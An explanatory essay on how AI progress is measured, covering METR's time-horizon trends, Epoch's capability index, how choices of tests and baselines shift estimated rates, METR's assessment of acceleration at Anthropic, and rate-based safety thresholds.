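Human time also needs to predict how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one by METR on video understanding and one by another team on many kinds of paid work, that found only a weak relationship between how long people took and how often AI succeeded. A long time horizon on such tasks would be hard to interpret.

### Errors in the human times

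METR treats each task's human time as exact, although many times come from a few people or from an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without this assumption. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

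The arithmetic helps to explain this stability. Suppose that the time a typical person would need, T, is related to METR's recorded time, t, by

log₂ T = a + b × log₂ t.

If b is 1 and only a is wrong, every task time is off by the same factor, so all the horizons change by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If b is not 1, the error grows with task length, and the true doubling time is METR's figure divided by b.

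The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is of the second kind. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. If two tasks differ tenfold in recorded time but would differ 15-fold if the same people had done both, then b is log 15 / log 10, or about 1.18, and a doubling time of four months would really be 3.4 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

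Agreement between METR's own datasets is weaker support for the trend than it may seem. The first release had 170 tasks and the second had 228, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155, so the second is not an independent replication. An error in the human times for the shared tasks would affect both.

### A predicted plateau

A steady doubling time in the past doesn't guarantee that growth will continue. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as it supported exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models:

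h = γ / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x rises steadily with the release date and γ is the highest horizon the curve can reach. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, x = 0, where h is exactly half of γ. They placed this point at 6 June 2025.

That date implies a ceiling of only three to four hours, assuming that in June the curve passed between METR's horizons for OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025, 1 hour 32 minutes) and Grok 4 (released in July, 1 hour 50 minutes). Opus 4.5 had already exceeded this ceiling by December 2025, but the newest model in the analysis was from November. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and by September GPT-6 Astra could do tasks about ten times as long as the ceiling. Neither the new tasks nor a 2.3-fold error in the human times could plausibly explain such a large difference.

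The S-curve had fitted the earlier data well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But this measure uses differences in the horizons themselves, so the longest horizons dominate it. A ten-minute error counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where the error on the four-minute horizon would count far more. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

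Their second model is harder to rule out. It multiplies the abilities of base models by the gains from training them to reason, with a separate S-curve for each. The curve for base models has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, and the curve for reasoning has its at 6 June 2026, so growth could stay rapid until mid-2026 before slowing. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November is evidence against a sharp slowdown, but that trend also covers earlier models, so it might not yet show a gradual slowdown since June.

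Ge, Bastani and Bastani offered their curves as a competing hypothesis and accepted that exponential growth might continue. Moss similarly found that four reasonable growth curves fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR avoids fitting S-curves because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. The two inflection points for recent progress show this problem, since they are a year apart but come from largely the same data.

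### Growth rate, level and date

Of the three kinds of statement people make from METR's data, the past growth rate on its software tasks is the most stable. The level is much less so, since a model's horizon can change by a factor of two or more with the treatment of human times. Dates fall in between, because when horizons grow quickly, a large error in the level becomes a modest error in time. If all horizons are wrong by a factor c, the date at which AI reaches a given length moves by

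doubling time × log₂ c.

With a doubling time of four months, the changes discussed above would have these effects:

| Change | Effect on horizon | Effect on date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction to its fitting procedure | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months later |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1.4 to 2.2 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.8 months earlier or later |
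| Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, for GPT-5 | 5.5 times lower | 9.8 months later |
| Moss's correction to 80% horizons | about 10 times lower | about 13 months later |

These shifts are small enough to allow some useful conclusions. Multiplying Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon by 2.3 gives 11.5 hours, so AI may have reached 50% success on eight-hour tasks by the end of 2025. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, so AI had very probably reached that level by September 2026. A claim that AI reached that level in a particular month would need much better evidence.

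Forecasts are less stable than estimates of when AI reached past levels, because errors in the growth rate accumulate. A doubling time of four months implies 64-fold growth over two years. If that doubling time is off by 10%, growth could be as low as about 44-fold or as high as about 102-fold, even if the exponential trend continues.

The growth rate also applies only to the kind of task METR used to measure it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from a pooled capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. If so, no fixed delay converts METR's dates into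 dates for real work, whereas a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. The extrapolation may account for some of the gap, although OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks.

Even a correct growth rate measures how long tasks take people, not how capable AI is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is a clear example. So even if horizons on METR's tasks double every four months, it doesn't follow that AI becomes more capable at any particular rate. For tasks that depend on judgement, METR doesn't yet have a reliable growth rate even in human time, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors,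 expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

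## Does AI progress look faster or slower depending on which models and tests are pooled?

METR's time horizons are based on how long people take to complete each task. Another approach estimates the difficulty of each test from AI results instead. Researchers can then put hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks on one scale and measure how fast the best models improve on it. The speed they find depends on which models and tests they include, and whether they find that progress has sped up depends on which earlier period they use for comparison.

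### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. An item response model assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The constant α describes how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

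Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known scale of this kind. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but they differ in steepness:

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a programming test, but only about 13 to do the same on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

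A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap C − D unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fixes the zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The two anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

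A rate of 15 points a year thus means little by itself. The ratio of two rates on the same scale, as in "twice as fast", doesn't depend on the unit, but it does assume that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects in *General capability* that modelling assumptions determine these intervals. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because each adds one unit to α × (C − D). A differently shaped curve would change these distances and could turn a steady climb into an accelerating one.

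### Dropping one test

The choice of tests can have the same effect. Suppose a company releases models A, B and C a year apart, and all three take the same three tests. For simplicity, let α be 1 on every test. The difference in ability between two models on one test is then the difference between their log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). Averaging these differences across the tests gives a simple overall estimate.

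| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Ability above A, all tests | Ability above A, without Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 12% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 27% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 73% | 50% | 98% | 3 | 2 |

From A to B, the log-odds rise by 1 on every test. From B to C, they rise by 1 on the first two tests and by about 4 on Test 3, for an average of 2. The rate of progress therefore doubles in the second year if all three tests are pooled and stays steady if Test 3 is left out, but A, B and C rank in the same order either way.

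The scores alone don't show which version is right. The acceleration is false if the questions in Test 3 leaked into model C's training data, but if Test 3 measures a skill that improved faster, dropping the test hides a real acceleration.

Anchoring the scale moves the discrepancy to another model. If A is fixed at 130 and C at 150, B scores 136.7 when all three tests are included and 140 when Test 3 is left out, although nobody has changed or retested B.

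Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that splitting a benchmark in two would effectively double its weight. If someone split Test 3 into two halves with the same scores, the second year's gain would rise from 2 to 2.5 without any new evidence.

### The same ranking, a different price trend

In a real example from economics, *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) asked how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. Zhu measured quality on an item response scale fitted to 4,605 scores for 782 models, and used ten of the benchmarks to link older and newer models.

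Zhu could check nine of those ten for signs that models released in different years responded to them differently, and six showed such signs. We would expect this if newer models had seen the questions in training, but it doesn't prove that they had.

Refitting the scale without the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998. The estimated fall in prices changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates:

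| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten linking tests | Without the six suspect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Draw repeatedly from the plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Annual falls of 0.89 and 0.38 in log price are price falls of 59% and 32%. Zhu had chosen the last treatment in advance. With it, the difference of 0.17 has an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so removing the tests may have had no effect. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

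The calculation shows where the difference comes from. With prices in logs,

price change at equal quality = change in average price − β × change in average capability,

where β is how much more a model costs if it is one unit more capable. Average prices rose slightly, so the whole decline comes from the second term. In the version that treats the estimates as exact, removing the six tests barely changed the gain in average capability, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48.

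Zhu's result is evidence that analyses can agree on which models are better and still disagree on quantities calculated from the distances between them, including the speed of progress. It is therefore not evidence that AI itself improved more slowly than people thought.

### Old models with new scores

Adding data can also change old scores. Epoch AI fits all its models and tests together, so a new result can change a test's estimated difficulty and therefore the score of every model that took it. Crosscoders have the same property because they fit several checkpoints jointly. Ho and colleagues expect the difficulty of the newest tests to be overestimated at first, because few models do well on them until later models add high scores.

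Epoch AI has published tables of ECI scores that show such shifts. One table covers models up to December 2025, and a later one also includes models from the summer of 2026:

| Model | Earlier table | Later table |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 3B | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.0 | 109.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
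| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

The gap between the smallest and largest LLaMA models shrank from 17.5 points to 13.8, although Meta released both in February 2023 and has not changed them. Gemini 3 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind, which is well within the margin of error. Scores close to the anchors changed least.

The estimated rate of AI progress may change because of a new method as well as new models and test results. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI fits the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and calculates uncertainty. Anyone comparing two rates of progress should therefore take both from the same version of the index.

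### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. To define their scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its steepness at 1. On this scale, the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

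They then looked for a change of pace with a program that fits two straight lines to the record-setting models and chooses the date where the lines meet. It reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. The program placed the break in April 2024, with progress of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold.

A program that chooses where to place a break in a trend will often find one in random variation. When Ho and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. If real doublings were as common as steady progress and the program detected all of them, 28% of the accelerations it reported would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only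 as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the ECI with data going back to December 2021. It found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. This is weak confirmation of the earlier result, because the method and much of the data are the same. METR's time horizons are more independent evidence, and they show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

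The strongest test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a set of math benchmarks, one straight line for all models predicted less accurately than separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

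WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in the rate of progress. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and math, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. An index that pooled more tests of judgement might show a smaller acceleration or none.

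The ratio also depends on how the models are divided. Splitting them by date gives rates of 15 and 8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. Splitting them by type gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, a ratio of 2.3. Models without reasoning also seem to have sped up, which complicates what the split by type suggests, that reasoning models caused the change. In the later table, the record for non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the next ten and a half months.

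### What "before" means

The ratio depends strongly on the earlier period, as the slow year from March 2023 shows. The table below uses the scores from Epoch AI's earlier table. Each row starts with a model that held the record at the time and ends with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The last column divides the later rate of 15 points a year by the rate for that row.

| Start of the "before" period | Points a year until April 2024 | Later progress compared with this |
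|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (Gopher) | 9.9 | 1.5 times as fast |
| March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | 4.2 | 3.6 times as fast |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1.4 | 11 times as fast |

Drawing a line between two models is cruder than fitting one to all of them. GPT-4's interval alone runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is too wide for the figure of 11 to be reliable. But fitting a line also requires choosing a starting point. An early start includes the rapid gains from Gopher to GPT-3.5, but Epoch AI warns that the data for that period are highly uncertain. Starting later gives better data over a shorter period, in which one unusually good or bad model can determine the rate.

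### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The choice of baseline began to matter in practice in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

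METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
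| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The range in the second row is more informative than the 95% interval because it shows how the result varies with the choices made, while the interval covers random variation under one set of choices. At the low end of the range, there was hardly any acceleration.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A third possibility is that other companies sped up less. In any case, the figure for all developers measures the whole field's progress, not just Anthropic's.

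Including unreleased models can also make progress look faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding recent internal models makes that argument hard to maintain, and it raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. The public cannot repeat this calculation. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that AECI uses about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, but hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal. Few results link the two, so AECI scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

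The public index offers some evidence that progress has sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months before, which makes the rate about 28 points a year, twice the earlier trend of 14. But this rate is calculated from two record-setting models, and the margin of error on the first is about three points either way.

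METR based its conclusions largely on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Globaia reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

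The baseline was itself a period of fast progress, beginning in March 2024, about when Epoch AI's index sped up from 8 to 15 points a year. The two findings don't apply to the same models and scale, but as an illustration, if they did, Anthropic's current rate would be 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6 times the rate before 2024. Progress that is "twice as fast" as the baseline could therefore be part of a much larger speedup over a longer period.

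Later accounts used a shorter baseline than METR's 19 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the past year with "the previous twelve months". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. Supporting that claim would require knowing the rate at two moments, while METR compared averages over two periods.

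### Using a trend as a safety threshold

Companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) objects that these thresholds differ between companies and often depend on internal tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one. It proposes common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it starts from expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, it proposes three steps: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it.

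Automated research has no single route to harm that one could model, but it could make many other risks arrive sooner. A trend can show that this is happening before anyone agrees on what full automation means. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the company for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A test of only whether AI can replace researchers would give no warning in that case. Anterola and colleagues also argue that a threshold based on the rate of progress would cover the language all three leading companies already use.

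Anthropic has adopted a threshold of this kind. As Cotra describes the policy, in force since July 2026, progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

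Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes false alarms less likely. On Epoch AI's index, an alarm set at twice the rate before April 2024 would trigger at 16 points a year. Progress after that date reached about 15, so new training methods would have nearly triggered it without any automated research. With 15 points a year as the baseline, the threshold is 30. But every burst of ordinary progress then raises the threshold for the next alarm.

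A baseline that moves forward each year has a worse problem, because it can miss steady acceleration. If the rate of progress rises by 30% every year, each year's rate is only 1.3 times the previous year's, so it would never reach a threshold of 2. Measured against a fixed starting year, the rate is 2.2 times as high after three years. But a fixed baseline needs a date before which AI contributed little, and that date is open to dispute. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and its ratio too low.

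The second condition in Anthropic's policy is also open to interpretation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress only 1.7 times as fast. Whether this meets the condition depends on whether AI has to explain the whole doubling or only most of it.

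A sharp threshold is also hard to apply to an uncertain ratio. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic, in the private version of the document, put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

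With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a rule that acts as soon as the interval includes 2 would trigger, but one that requires the central estimate to exceed 2 would not. The first rule works better as an early warning if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from acting too late, but it also rewards a developer for producing precise data only when those data are reassuring. Fixing the tests, models and baseline period in advance would at least prevent the developer from choosing them after seeing the result.
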